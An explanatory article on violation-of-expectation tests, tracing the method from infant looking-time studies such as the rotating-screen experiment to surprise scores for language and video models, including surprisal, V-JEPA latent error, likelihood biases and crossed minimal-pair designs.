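# Violation-of-expectation tests of what predictive models have learned

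## What is a violation-of-expectation test?

A violation-of-expectation test checks whether a predictive model has learned a particular rule. The tester gives the model two inputs that are alike except that the first follows the rule and the second breaks it, then compares how badly the model predicted each. A worse prediction for the rule-breaking input counts as evidence that the model had learned the rule. Developmental psychologists developed the method in the 1980s to study infants, who cannot say what they know. Computer scientists have since applied it to models of language, video and scientific data.

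In the simplest example, a language model reads the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", the grammatical choice is "are" rather than "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys". To test whether the model has learned agreement, a tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two verbs. A tester can also show a video model two clips in which a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops. The ball is still there in one clip and missing in the other. The model predicts the upcoming frames in each clip, and if its error is larger when the ball is missing, it may have learned that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight.

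A predictive model is trained to predict missing or future parts of its data, such as the next word or the next few frames. "Surprise" is a technical term that doesn't imply feeling. For a language model, it is usually surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that occurred. For a video model, it is usually prediction error, the distance between the model's prediction and what followed. The term "surprise score" covers both. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in whether they follow the tested rule.

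The tester ultimately wants to learn about the model's representation of its data, which is the internal activity that encodes information about the input and produces the predictions. This activity can encode regularities of very different depth. A surface regularity is a pattern, such as words that often occur together or a typical colour or motion, that helps the model predict without representing the rule under test. Learned structure is a regularity encoded so that the model's expectations carry over to new cases where surface regularities no longer help.

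A violation-of-expectation test requires only a model's predictions, which is a large part of its appeal. Two other methods for studying a representation use the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on this activity to see whether it contains some piece of information. In a causal intervention, they change the activity and observe how the output changes.

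### The inference and its weak step

The reasoning behind the test runs as follows.

1. A model that has learned a rule uses the rule when it predicts.
2. The test input breaks that rule and nothing else.
3. The model's surprise score is higher for this input than for its matched partner.
4. So the model has learned the rule.

Step 2 causes most of the problems, because it is very hard to break a rule without changing anything else, and any other change may have raised the score. Suppose the tester had used the shorter sentence "The keys are on the table" and its ungrammatical version with "is". A model that had only stored which words tend to appear next to each other would pass without having learned agreement, because "keys are" is common and "keys is" is rare. The video has the same problem. A model that only carries patches of colour forward from earlier frames would also make a larger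 error when the ball fails to reappear.

A line of probability theory makes the point exact. Write R for "the model has learned the rule" and S for "surprise rose". Then

odds(R given S) = odds(R) × P(S given R) / P(S given not R)

The numerator, the chance that surprise would rise in a model that had learned the rule, is usually high. The value of a test therefore depends on the denominator, the chance that surprise would have risen in a model that had not learned the rule. If word-pair statistics alone would have produced the rise, the ratio is close to one and the tester has learned little about whether the model learned the rule.

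This is why the longer sentence is the better test. In "The keys to the cabinet is", the verb follows "cabinet", and "cabinet is" is an ordinary pair, so a model that relied on neighbouring words would favour "is" over the correct "are". A higher surprise score for "is" is therefore evidence that the model relies on more than neighbouring words. The most famous infant experiment has the same design.

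### The rotating screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just seen hidden. He concluded that for a young infant, an object out of sight no longer exists. The psychologist T. G. R. Bower objected that searching also takes coordinated movement, and devised tasks that tracked infants' eye movements instead. Other researchers found confounds in those tasks or could not replicate the results (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*), so there was still a need for a test that did not require searching.

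Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, based a violation-of-expectation test on habituation, a procedure that infant researchers already trusted. An infant who sees the same thing repeatedly looks at it for less and less time, and looks longer when something new appears. The three psychologists thought infants might also look longer at something impossible.

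They tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and twelve days. Each infant first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until looking time had fallen by at least half, which took about seven trials. The experimenters then placed a yellow box where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen rose until it met the box at 120 degrees, then swung back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone, and the box reappeared in the same place when the screen swung back. To create this illusion, the experimenters used a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it, and switched the lights from one screen to the other in mid-swing. They also switched the lights during the habituation trials so that the flicker would be familiar.

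The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004), even though it was the more familiar one. They had been watching its 180-degree swing for several minutes, while the 120-degree swing of the possible event was new to them. Infants who had forgotten the box and responded only to new movements should have looked longer at the possible event. As with "cabinet is", the superficial explanation and the rule-based explanation make opposite predictions.

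Infants might also look longer at a long swing because it is more fun to watch than a short one. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore showed 22 other infants the same two swings with the box off to one side, so that both swings were possible. These infants had no overall preference (F(1,88) = 0.67, p = 0.42). However, those who saw the long swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials, though not afterwards.

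### Novelty, familiarity and impossibility

The design assumes that infants prefer what is new. They do not always. After a short exposure infants often prefer the familiar thing, apparently because they have not finished taking it in, and only later turn to the new one. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, showed with some simple algebra what this does to the 1985 result. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, CS the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, CB the effect of a change in whether a block is present, and P the effect of impossibility. An effect enters with a plus sign where the change or the impossibility occurs and with a minus sign where it does not. For infants habituated to the full swing with no block, the model gives

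looking at the impossible event = L − CS + CB + P

looking at the possible event = L + CS + CB − P

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2P − 2CS. The 1985 experiment found a positive difference, but that result alone can't separate P from CS. The difference would be positive if infants react to impossibility (P is above zero), but also if they know nothing about solid objects and prefer the swing they have already seen (P is zero and CS is negative).

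To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of twelve infants, each to a different event, and then tested every infant on four events. Changes in the screen and the block accounted for the looking times well, and adding impossibility to the model explained nothing further (F(1,104) = 0.0097, p = 0.92). The group that saw the 1985 sequence looked for an average of 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 seconds at the possible one, the reverse of the original finding, although the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had fewer trials to get used to the screen were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

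The algebra is right, and it applies to any test that rests on a single pair. The conclusion that infants ignored impossibility is less certain, because twelve infants per group is a small sample for inferring that an effect is absent. The familiarity account also doesn't easily explain the 1985 control. When the box stood to one side, the long swing was just as familiar, but the infants showed no overall preference for it. Margoni and colleagues add a later result of Baillargeon's with infants of three and a half months. Those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never habituated looked equally at both. If unfinished processing were the cause, the infants who never habituated should have shown the preference, and the quick habituators should not have.

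Some experiments avoid the question by dropping habituation. In one that Margoni and colleagues describe, nothing was made familiar beforehand. Infants of four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed in place both times. They looked longer at the box in mid-air, but not when the hand kept hold of it. However, what determines whether infants prefer the familiar or the new is poorly understood, according to *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large-scale study of when they switch from the first preference to the second.

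### The dispute over the method

In *Great expectations*, a defence of the method's validity, Stahl and Kibbe (2022) wrote that infant researchers had used it in thousands of studies. Researchers had extended it from solid objects to other people's goals, false beliefs and fairness. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) proposed that the field give up the method.

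Paulus questions two inferences, one from looking to surprise and the other from surprise to knowledge. The first is weak because people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and can be surprised without staring. The second is weak because an event can surprise someone who doesn't grasp the particular principle the experimenter had in mind. Paulus also cites a computer model by Gregor Schöner and Esther Thelen that reproduced the rotating-screen results using only activation and inhibition, with no concept of an object. The model also produced some order effects that had puzzled the experimenters. Another objection is that infants show few signs in daily life of the abilities that researchers infer from these studies, and older children sometimes fail other tests of the same abilities. Defenders can always reply that the other tests were too demanding, which makes their position hard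 to refute.

Margoni and colleagues, who include Baillargeon, one of the method's inventors, write that a difference in looking time is never sufficient by itself for a firm conclusion. Control conditions are needed to rule out other explanations, and their examples come from a study of fairness. Nine-month-old infants looked longer when a person gave two items to one puppet and none to another than when each puppet got one. The unequal arrangement might just have been more eye-catching, so the experimenters repeated the scene with puppets that neither moved nor talked, and the preference disappeared. Infants might also have expected similar individuals to own similar amounts, which is a shallower expectation than fairness. To test this, the experimenters had the person merely uncover items that were already in front of the puppets, and again infants looked equally at both outcomes. A third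 kind of control changes the situation so that the supposed rule predicts a different outcome, and checks that looking times change to match.

Critics reply that someone can always think of another low-level explanation. Margoni and colleagues answer that most such explanations are far-fetched as accounts of a baby. In one experiment, a toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a window in it. One low-level explanation of the results requires infants to look only at a thin horizontal strip level with the rabbit's face and never notice the large window above. Their answer is fair for infants but much less useful for neural networks, because nobody has comparable grounds for saying which shortcuts would be unnatural for a network.

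They also limit what can be concluded from surprise or its absence. Infants are sometimes surprised by events that are possible. At seven and a half months they look longer when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle, because they have acquired the faulty rule that at least half of the base needs support. Surprise therefore shows what the infant expects, whether or not the expectation is correct. A lack of surprise proves little about what the infant expects. Before about eleven and a half months, infants do not react when an object changes colour behind a screen. Margoni and colleagues attribute this to infants leaving colour out of their representation of the event, so infants may well still expect objects to keep their properties.

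### A meta-analysis of 76 studies

Much of this argument had gone on over individual experiments with a couple of dozen infants each. Shari Liu, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, put the general question to OneNeuro (2024) in terms of a ball that floats in the air: do babies look longer because the sight is new, or because it violates physics? Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a team that included Liu, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. From each study they took three consecutive trials, and from these they computed two differences:

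violation-of-expectation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

perceptual-novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation event

The second formula works because the expected event breaks no rule but still looks different from what the infant has been watching. The infants' response to it therefore measures how they react to a visual change alone, with the same infants and apparatus as in the unexpected event.

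| | Unexpected event | Visual novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect (95% interval) | 0.290 (0.208 to 0.372) | 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) |
| Extra looking time | 2.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Studies with an effect above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| What predicted its size | the infants' age | whether the study habituated the infants |

The standardised effect expresses the difference in looking time relative to how much looking times vary. Both effects are fairly small, and they do not differ significantly. The last row matters more, because it shows that the two effects changed under different conditions. If surprise at the unexpected event were only another reaction to visual change, the same conditions should strengthen or weaken both. Studies that habituated infants fully, instead of giving everyone a fixed number of trials, found a larger novelty effect but no larger violation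 effect. Studies of older infants found a smaller violation effect and no change in the novelty effect. Individual infants who habituated faster also responded more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to the unexpected event. Kunin and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence.

Looking time at the expected event appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so an error in it would raise one effect and lower the other. To check for this, the team estimated both effects in a single statistical model, and the effects still had separate predictors. One test for publication bias found signs of it in the violation effect, and another found none. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to 0.166 or 0.228, depending on the method, both still clearly above zero. The finding about age is hard to interpret because researchers may give younger infants simpler experiments. Neither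 the 1985 experiment nor the challenge by Bogartz and colleagues is among the 76 studies, so the analysis does not settle the dispute over the rotating screen.

The average over 76 studies makes it hard to argue that these experiments measure only visual novelty, but it is weaker evidence about what the infants expected. A shallow expectation, such as that similar individuals own similar amounts, would produce a violation effect just as a deep one would. Telling the two apart still requires controls in each experiment.

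### When the subject is a model

Computer scientists now use the same kind of test on artificial systems. Margoni and colleagues count this among the method's strengths, though they judged the results up to the time of writing to be mixed. Testing a model avoids the first weak link that Paulus identified, the inference from looking to surprise, because the tester reads the error directly from the model's output. An infant also tires, remembers earlier trials and may start responding superficially after too many of them, so most studies get only a few measurements from each child. Margoni and colleagues therefore treat the infant test as a yes-or-no instrument that cannot rank violations by how surprising they are. With a model, a tester can instead run thousands of minimal pairs, starting afresh each time, and compare the scores pair by pair.

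The second link, from surprise to knowledge, is as weak for models as for infants, and in one respect it is weaker, because there is usually no habituation phase. Baillargeon and colleagues used that phase to make the movement that would later be impossible familiar to their infants, at least within the experiment. What is familiar to a model depends on its training data, which the tester seldom chose. Inputs that break a rule of grammar or physics are also rare in ordinary text and video, so unexpected inputs tend to be unfamiliar too. The second formula of Kunin and colleagues has no direct counterpart for models, because there is no last habituation trial to subtract. The tester has to control for familiarity through the choice of inputs, using sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet is", where the familiar word pair "cabinet is" makes the sentence ungrammatical, or sets of clips in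 which every ending appears equally often in possible and impossible cases.

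## How is a model's surprise measured?

How testers score surprise depends on what the model outputs. A language model outputs probabilities, and testers can calculate surprisal directly from them. Most video models instead output a predicted frame or a set of internal numbers, and testers have devised several ways to score surprise from these outputs.

### Surprisal in a language model

If a model gave a word the probability p, the word's surprisal in bits is

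surprisal = −log₂ p

A word that the model predicted with certainty has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.05 (the numbers are invented). Then

surprisal of "are" = −log₂ 0.20 = 2.32 bits

surprisal of "is" = −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits

The gap of 2 bits means that the model gave "are" four times the probability of "is". The remaining 0.75 of the probability went to other words, such as "were" and "in", so even the correct verb has a surprisal well above zero, but only the gap is relevant to agreement.

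The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

surprisal of a sentence = Σ −log₂ P(word t | all words before t)

A tester can compare these sums or only the values for the two verbs. The results may differ because the sums also include the words after the verb, which a wrong verb can make harder or easier to predict.

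Surprisal is calculated for an exact string of characters. Katz (2026) warns in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model may divide its probability for one answer among "Paris", "PARIS" and "Paris" with a space in front. Each version then has a higher surprisal than the answer as a whole.

### Masked language models

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in blanked-out words from the words on both sides. It has no next-word probabilities to multiply, and the probability of a sentence cannot be broken down into masked-word probabilities (*Transparency at the Source*, 2023). Julian Salazar and colleagues proposed a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). The tester blanks out the first word, records the log probability the model gives it, restores it, and moves on to the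 next:

pseudo-log-likelihood = Σ log P(word t | all the other words)

The surprise score is the negative of this sum. It differs from the surprisal of the sentence because the model uses each word to help predict the others. In "The keys to the cabinet is", the clash between "keys" and "is" can raise the score twice, once when the model predicts "keys" and again when it predicts "is".

The method also has a flaw, which Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, traced to how these models split rare words. BERT reads "souvenir" as three pieces, "so", "uven" and "ir". Any one piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so the word looks far more predictable than it is. Among their test sentences, the ones with more pieces even scored as less surprising on average. Their fix is to hide the later pieces of the same word as well when scoring each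 piece. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, changing only the scoring raised one model's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7%.

### Pixels, hidden states and noise

If a video model outputs the next frame, the simplest surprise score is the squared difference between predicted and actual pixel values, added up over the frame. This is closely related to surprisal. Suppose the model's output for each pixel, x̂, is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and x is the value that occurred. Then

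−ln P(frame) = ½ Σ (x − x̂)² + constant

so squared error ranks frames exactly as surprisal would under that assumption.

Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, used this score on a model that keeps a compact hidden state and predicts how the state will change. A decoder turns each predicted state into a picture. The score is the decoder's negative log-likelihood, −ln P(frame | hidden state). They point out that this differs from surprisal proper, the negative log probability of the frames themselves. The error can also come from pixels other than those the tester had in mind. When a sphere passed behind two columns without appearing in the gap between them, the error was large around the edges of the columns. Some testers therefore measure the error only at the place and time of the violation.

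The same team had earlier used the hidden state itself, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022). Before each frame arrives, the model has a probability distribution over possible hidden states, called the prior. It revises this into a posterior once it has processed the frame. The surprise score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

divergence = Σ posterior × log (posterior / prior)

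The score is zero if the frame doesn't change the model's estimate of where the objects are, and it grows with the size of the change. It can be low even when pixel error is high. For example, flickering static is very hard to predict pixel by pixel, but it may hardly alter that estimate.

Diffusion models, which generate most synthetic video, need another approach. They learn by predicting the random noise that has been added to real clips. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) turns this training task into a surprise score. It adds the same noise to a possible and an impossible clip, runs both through the model, and measures the squared error of the noise predictions, averaged over ten noise levels. The clip with the higher error counts as more surprising. The model doesn't have to predict a separate future, because the noise covers the entire clip. The error, called the denoising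 loss, serves as a measure of surprise because it approximates the negative log-likelihood. Strictly, the loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood (up to a constant), so the clip with the lower loss is not guaranteed to have the higher likelihood. The score is a reasonable proxy, but it could rank two clips wrongly when their scores are close.

### Latent prediction in V-JEPA

Pixel error counts mistakes in every visual detail, including leaves and shadows. Latent prediction avoids this by comparing internal representations instead of pixels. The best-known example is V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it for intuitive physics in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

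1. The training program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and hides large blocks of the picture for the clip's full duration.
2. A neural network called the context encoder converts the visible parts into lists of numbers, the representation.
3. A target encoder, which has the same architecture, processes the complete clip. Its output for the hidden parts is what the model has to predict.
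4. A third network, the predictor, estimates those hidden representations from the visible ones.
5. The training program adds up the absolute differences between estimate and target (the L1 distance) and adjusts the context encoder and predictor to reduce the total.

The target encoder learns only by slowly copying the context encoder:

new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × context weights

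α starts at 0.998, so at first each step moves the target encoder 0.2% of the way toward the other encoder. This slow copying helps prevent both encoders from giving the same output for every clip, which would make perfect prediction trivial.

For the test, Garrido and colleagues freeze all three networks and change what is hidden. The context encoder now receives the first C frames of a window, and the predictor estimates the representation of the next M frames:

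surprise at t = ‖ predictor(context encoder(first C frames)) − target encoder(all C + M frames) ‖₁

The researchers keep only the part of the target for the M future frames, then slide the window along the video and repeat. The flagship model was trained only to fill in hidden regions, not to predict the future. This mattered less than one might expect, since a variant that also had the last quarter of each training clip hidden seems to have done slightly worse on the physics test.

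A low latent error, however, can mean either that the model has no expectation about the property that changed or that the encoder discarded that property before the comparison. The second can happen because training rewards the encoder for keeping predictable information and dropping fine detail. Suppose a representation holds only an object's position and size, and a red ball rolls behind a screen and comes out blue. If the model predicted (4.0, 1.0) and the target encoder gives (4.1, 1.0), the error is 0.1, the same as if the ball had stayed red. Margoni and colleagues gave this second explanation for young infants who do not react when a hidden object changes colour. With a network, a tester can check by training a linear probe to read the colour from the target representation. If the probe succeeds, the encoder kept the information and the predictor is the likelier cause of the low error.

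### Surprise and uncertainty

An outcome can be surprising without breaking a rule. Imagine a fair wheel with 32 numbers. Whatever number comes up had a probability of 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits, yet nothing odd has happened. Now imagine that a video model gives a probability of 31/32 to the ball still being there when the screen drops, and the ball is gone. The surprisal is again 5 bits. What separates the two cases is entropy, the average surprisal that the model's own prediction implies:

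entropy = Σ p × (−log₂ p)

The entropy of the wheel prediction is also 5 bits, so the outcome was exactly as surprising as the prediction implied. The entropy of the ball prediction is only 0.2 bits, and the outcome's surprisal exceeded it by 4.8 bits. Comparing surprisal with entropy therefore lets a tester distinguish a confident prediction that failed from an uncertain one. When Katz had language models rate items on numerical scales, entropy tended to separate ambiguous items from easy ones.

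Comparing surprisal with entropy is unnecessary for "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Both verbs follow the same words, so the entropy is the same and cancels out of the difference in surprisal. The comparison matters when the two inputs differ before the violation, or when the tester scores only one input.

Most video scores don't account for how uncertain the model was about each frame. V-JEPA outputs a single estimate without probabilities, and using a squared error with a fixed standard deviation amounts to assuming the model is equally uncertain about every frame. To work around this, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues left the first three frames out of their plot of surprise, because the model is still very uncertain there. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA's error jumped when an object entered the scene, which is physically possible but hard to predict. On IntPhys,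 a set of simulated clips, they took the lowest error over several context lengths for each starting frame. If at least one of those contexts includes the object's entry, the model no longer has to predict it and the jump disappears.

### Likelihood favours simple inputs

Raw likelihood can also mislead more systematically. A model can give a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar kind of image than to the kind it was trained on, although the opposite once seemed obvious. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored new CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers. The average surprisal was 3.464 bits per colour value for the new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values,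 so the house numbers were about 3,300 bits less surprising per image. Two other types of model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tied the effect to simplicity. They used the size of an image's compressed file as a measure of its complexity, and for models trained on CIFAR-10 its correlation with likelihood was stronger than −0.9. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all. In a controlled experiment, they took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose as the images became plainer. They proposed a corrected score, with both terms in bits per colour value:

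corrected surprise = −log₂ P(image) − compressed size

When surprise was measured by Glow's raw likelihood, images of house numbers scored as more surprising than CIFAR-10 images in only about 8% of comparisons. The correction raised this to 95%. It helped much less with CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, where the figure for one model rose from 53% to 54%.

Later work has explained part of the puzzle. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that the most probable inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. They therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical for the model, treating unusually high likelihoods as suspicious along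 with unusually low ones. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simple images can lie in regions where the model's density is high but the total probability is small, so the model does not generate them.

Newer models still show this bias. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that networks of many designs rank smooth, plain images as more probable, even after training on a single example. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias in rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. Outside images, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that smoothed brain recordings got higher likelihoods than real ones. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) indicates that the bias is rare in tables of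 data.

In a violation-of-expectation test, the violation itself can distort the surprise score by making the input simpler or busier. A ball that vanishes leaves plainer frames, which can hide a real rise in surprise, while a ball that appears from nowhere adds edges and colour, which can raise the score of a model that has learned nothing about objects. Yuan and colleagues kept the camera, lighting and textures the same within each pair, expecting any preference for a visual style to cancel out. Yet on clips of waving cloth, six of their twelve models had the lower error on the impossible clip in more than 80% of pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, so something in the impossible clips must have made them easier. The team suggests a bias towards simplicity as one possible reason for the models' poor results. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic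 Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects a diffusion model's likelihood estimate at low noise levels. That would fit the team's suggestion, since the LikePhys score averages over all noise levels, including low ones.

### Choices that change the verdict

Two testers can run the same inputs through the same model and reach different conclusions, for example if only one of them corrects for sentence length. If one sentence has 10 words and 40 bits of surprise, and another has 12 words and 45 bits, the second is more surprising in total but less surprising per word (3.75 bits against 4).

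With video, the tester has to combine many errors into one score. If 99 windows have an error of 0.50 and the window with the violation has 0.60, the mean is 0.501 and the maximum is 0.60. The maximum shows the violation more clearly, but it may also be high because a lawful event was hard to predict. Garrido and colleagues found that the mean worked better for matched pairs, where the difficulty of the scene cancels out, and the maximum worked better for clips scored individually.

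Context length and frame rate determine what video the model can base its predictions on. Sixteen frames cover about two seconds of video at 7.5 frames per second and more than ten seconds at 1.5. The slower rate keeps a hidden object's last appearance within the window, but makes motion jerky. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best result for each physical rule on the test clips themselves. This inflates accuracy, though they did the same for the untrained networks they used as a baseline. With a fixed context of two frames, V-JEPA's accuracy fell only slightly.

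How surprise is summarized across pairs of clips can also affect the conclusion. In 2022, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used one pair of clips for each of four rules about how blocks support each other. They measured how quickly the gap in surprise grew during training and concluded that the model learned the rules in the same order as infants. A year later, the same researchers used 80 pairs per rule, calculated the share of pairs in which the impossible clip had the larger error for most of its frames, and concluded that the order did not match that of infants. Switching between decoder likelihood and divergence made little difference in the later study, so the reversal probably came from the larger test set or from counting pairs instead of measuring gaps.

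Surprise scores from different models are not directly comparable. Different language models divide text into different pieces, and latent distances have no common unit. If an encoder and its predictor both produced numbers ten times as large, every error would be ten times as large, with no change in what the model had learned. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) points out that baseline errors also differ between settings within one model. V-JEPA's average error on clips about object permanence was 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones, and errors varied by more than that within each group. The difference was consistent only when clips were compared within matched pairs. To rank several models, researchers therefore compare pairwise accuracy, which depends only on which input in each pair had the higher score.

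## How can a test rule out surface regularities?

A language model learns only from the statistics of text, but a system can learn hidden structure from plain strings of words, and a system that outputs probabilities can also have a hierarchical grammar inside it. Everything a language model learns is in one sense a statistical regularity, and some critics conclude from this that it can't have learned grammar at all. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman". They point out that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound. Whether a particular model has learned hierarchical structure is an empirical question.

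Surface regularities and learned structure differ in how far an expectation generalizes. Two models might both predict "are" after "keys", one because it has stored which verb usually follows each noun, and the other because it encodes whether the subject is plural and predicts the verb from that. They behave identically on familiar nouns and differ only on a noun that has never appeared with a verb, because the first model has no stored verb for it.

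In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing it on new pictures of the same kind could not show which. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned location. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

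Learned structure is a matter of degree, because a model's expectation may hold under some changes of words, objects or settings and not others. A claim that a model has learned a rule is incomplete without a list of the changes under which the expectation held.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two new words to two models that accept both images and text. One word referred to a single imaginary creature and the other to several. The captions were the same for both words, so only the pictures showed which was plural. The words entered the models' vocabulary without a spelling, so the models could not use a final "s" to identify the plural. Training adjusted only the numbers that represent the new words. The researchers then tested verb agreement in text alone, with up to three distracting nouns between the new word and the verb. Both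 models chose the correct verb more often than chance, though less often than for real nouns, and accuracy fell as the number of distracting nouns increased. Counts of neighbouring words could not have produced the above-chance accuracy, because the new words had never appeared with a singular or plural verb.

A model that has learned a category should also extend an expectation to unseen members of that category but not to members of other categories. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on strings of tokens from categories labelled M, N, P and Q. After one kind of beginning, the training data contained only Q tokens from a single subcategory. Early in training, the model nevertheless gave some other Q tokens a higher probability there than some Q tokens it had seen in that position. It never gave N or P tokens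 such a high probability, although they hadn't appeared there either. A table of raw counts would have treated all the unseen tokens alike.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair rules out many surface regularities by keeping them the same in both inputs. In *BLiMP* (2019), the two sentences of a pair are equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Anything they share before the difference, such as the topic or an odd noun, affects both scores and largely cancels out.

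A model can prefer one sentence in a pair just because the word that differs is more common. "Is" is more common than "are", for example, and a model that always favoured "is" would pass every pair with a singular subject and fail every pair with a plural one. A crossed design corrects for this by using both kinds of subject equally. "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet" are each followed once by "is" and once by "are", so each verb occurs in one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model that always favoured "is" would then pass only half the pairs, the same as guessing.

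### Why a crossed design works

A crossed design combines two contexts, A and B, with two outcomes, 1 and 2. Suppose the rule allows outcome 1 only after A and outcome 2 only after B. Let a and b be the surprise that each context contributes regardless of the outcome, and x and y the surprise that each outcome contributes regardless of the context. Let k be the extra surprise when context and outcome don't fit together. The four surprise scores are then

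possible: S(A1) = a + x

possible: S(B2) = b + y

impossible: S(A2) = a + y + k

impossible: S(B1) = b + x + k

This form fits any four scores, since k may also be zero or negative. Subtracting the two possible cases from the two impossible ones gives

(a + y + k) + (b + x + k) − (a + x) − (b + y) = 2k

Each context and each outcome occurs once on either side of the subtraction, so a, b, x and y all cancel. This leaves the interaction, the part of the surprise that depends on the combination of context and outcome. If one outcome is hard for a model to predict in every context, that difficulty doesn't affect the result.

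An invented example shows what can go wrong without crossing. A ball drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Suppose a video model's error is 0.50 whenever the ball stops and 0.44 whenever it falls, whatever is underneath.

| | Ball stops | Ball falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 0.50 (possible) | 0.44 (impossible) |
| Gap | 0.50 (impossible) | 0.44 (possible) |

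A tester who used only gaps would find a higher error for the impossible clip every time and report 100% accuracy, while one who used only solid platforms would report 0%. Using both settings gives 50% accuracy and an interaction of (0.44 + 0.50) − (0.50 + 0.44) = 0. The model merely finds a stopping ball harder to predict and has learned nothing about support. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) found behavior like this in a real model, V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA.

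Pairwise accuracy and the interaction can also disagree. Suppose impossibility raises the model's error only slightly, with k = 0.02. Over the gap, the errors are now 0.52 for stopping and 0.44 for falling, which is the right order. On the platform, they are 0.50 for stopping and 0.46 for falling, which is still the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy stays at 50%, although the interaction has risen to 0.04. A tester who reports only pairwise accuracy can miss a weak but real expectation when one outcome is much harder to predict than the other.

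### Four videos, four sentences

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, built the IntPhys clips on this plan. The clips that test object permanence start with one or two objects in view. A screen rises to hide them completely, then lowers to reveal one or two objects. The video is possible if the number of objects stays the same and impossible if it changes. The researchers made the four videos by joining each beginning to each ending, so the two impossible videos together contain exactly the same frames as the two possible ones. A model that scored every frame separately and added up the scores would get the same total for both pairs.

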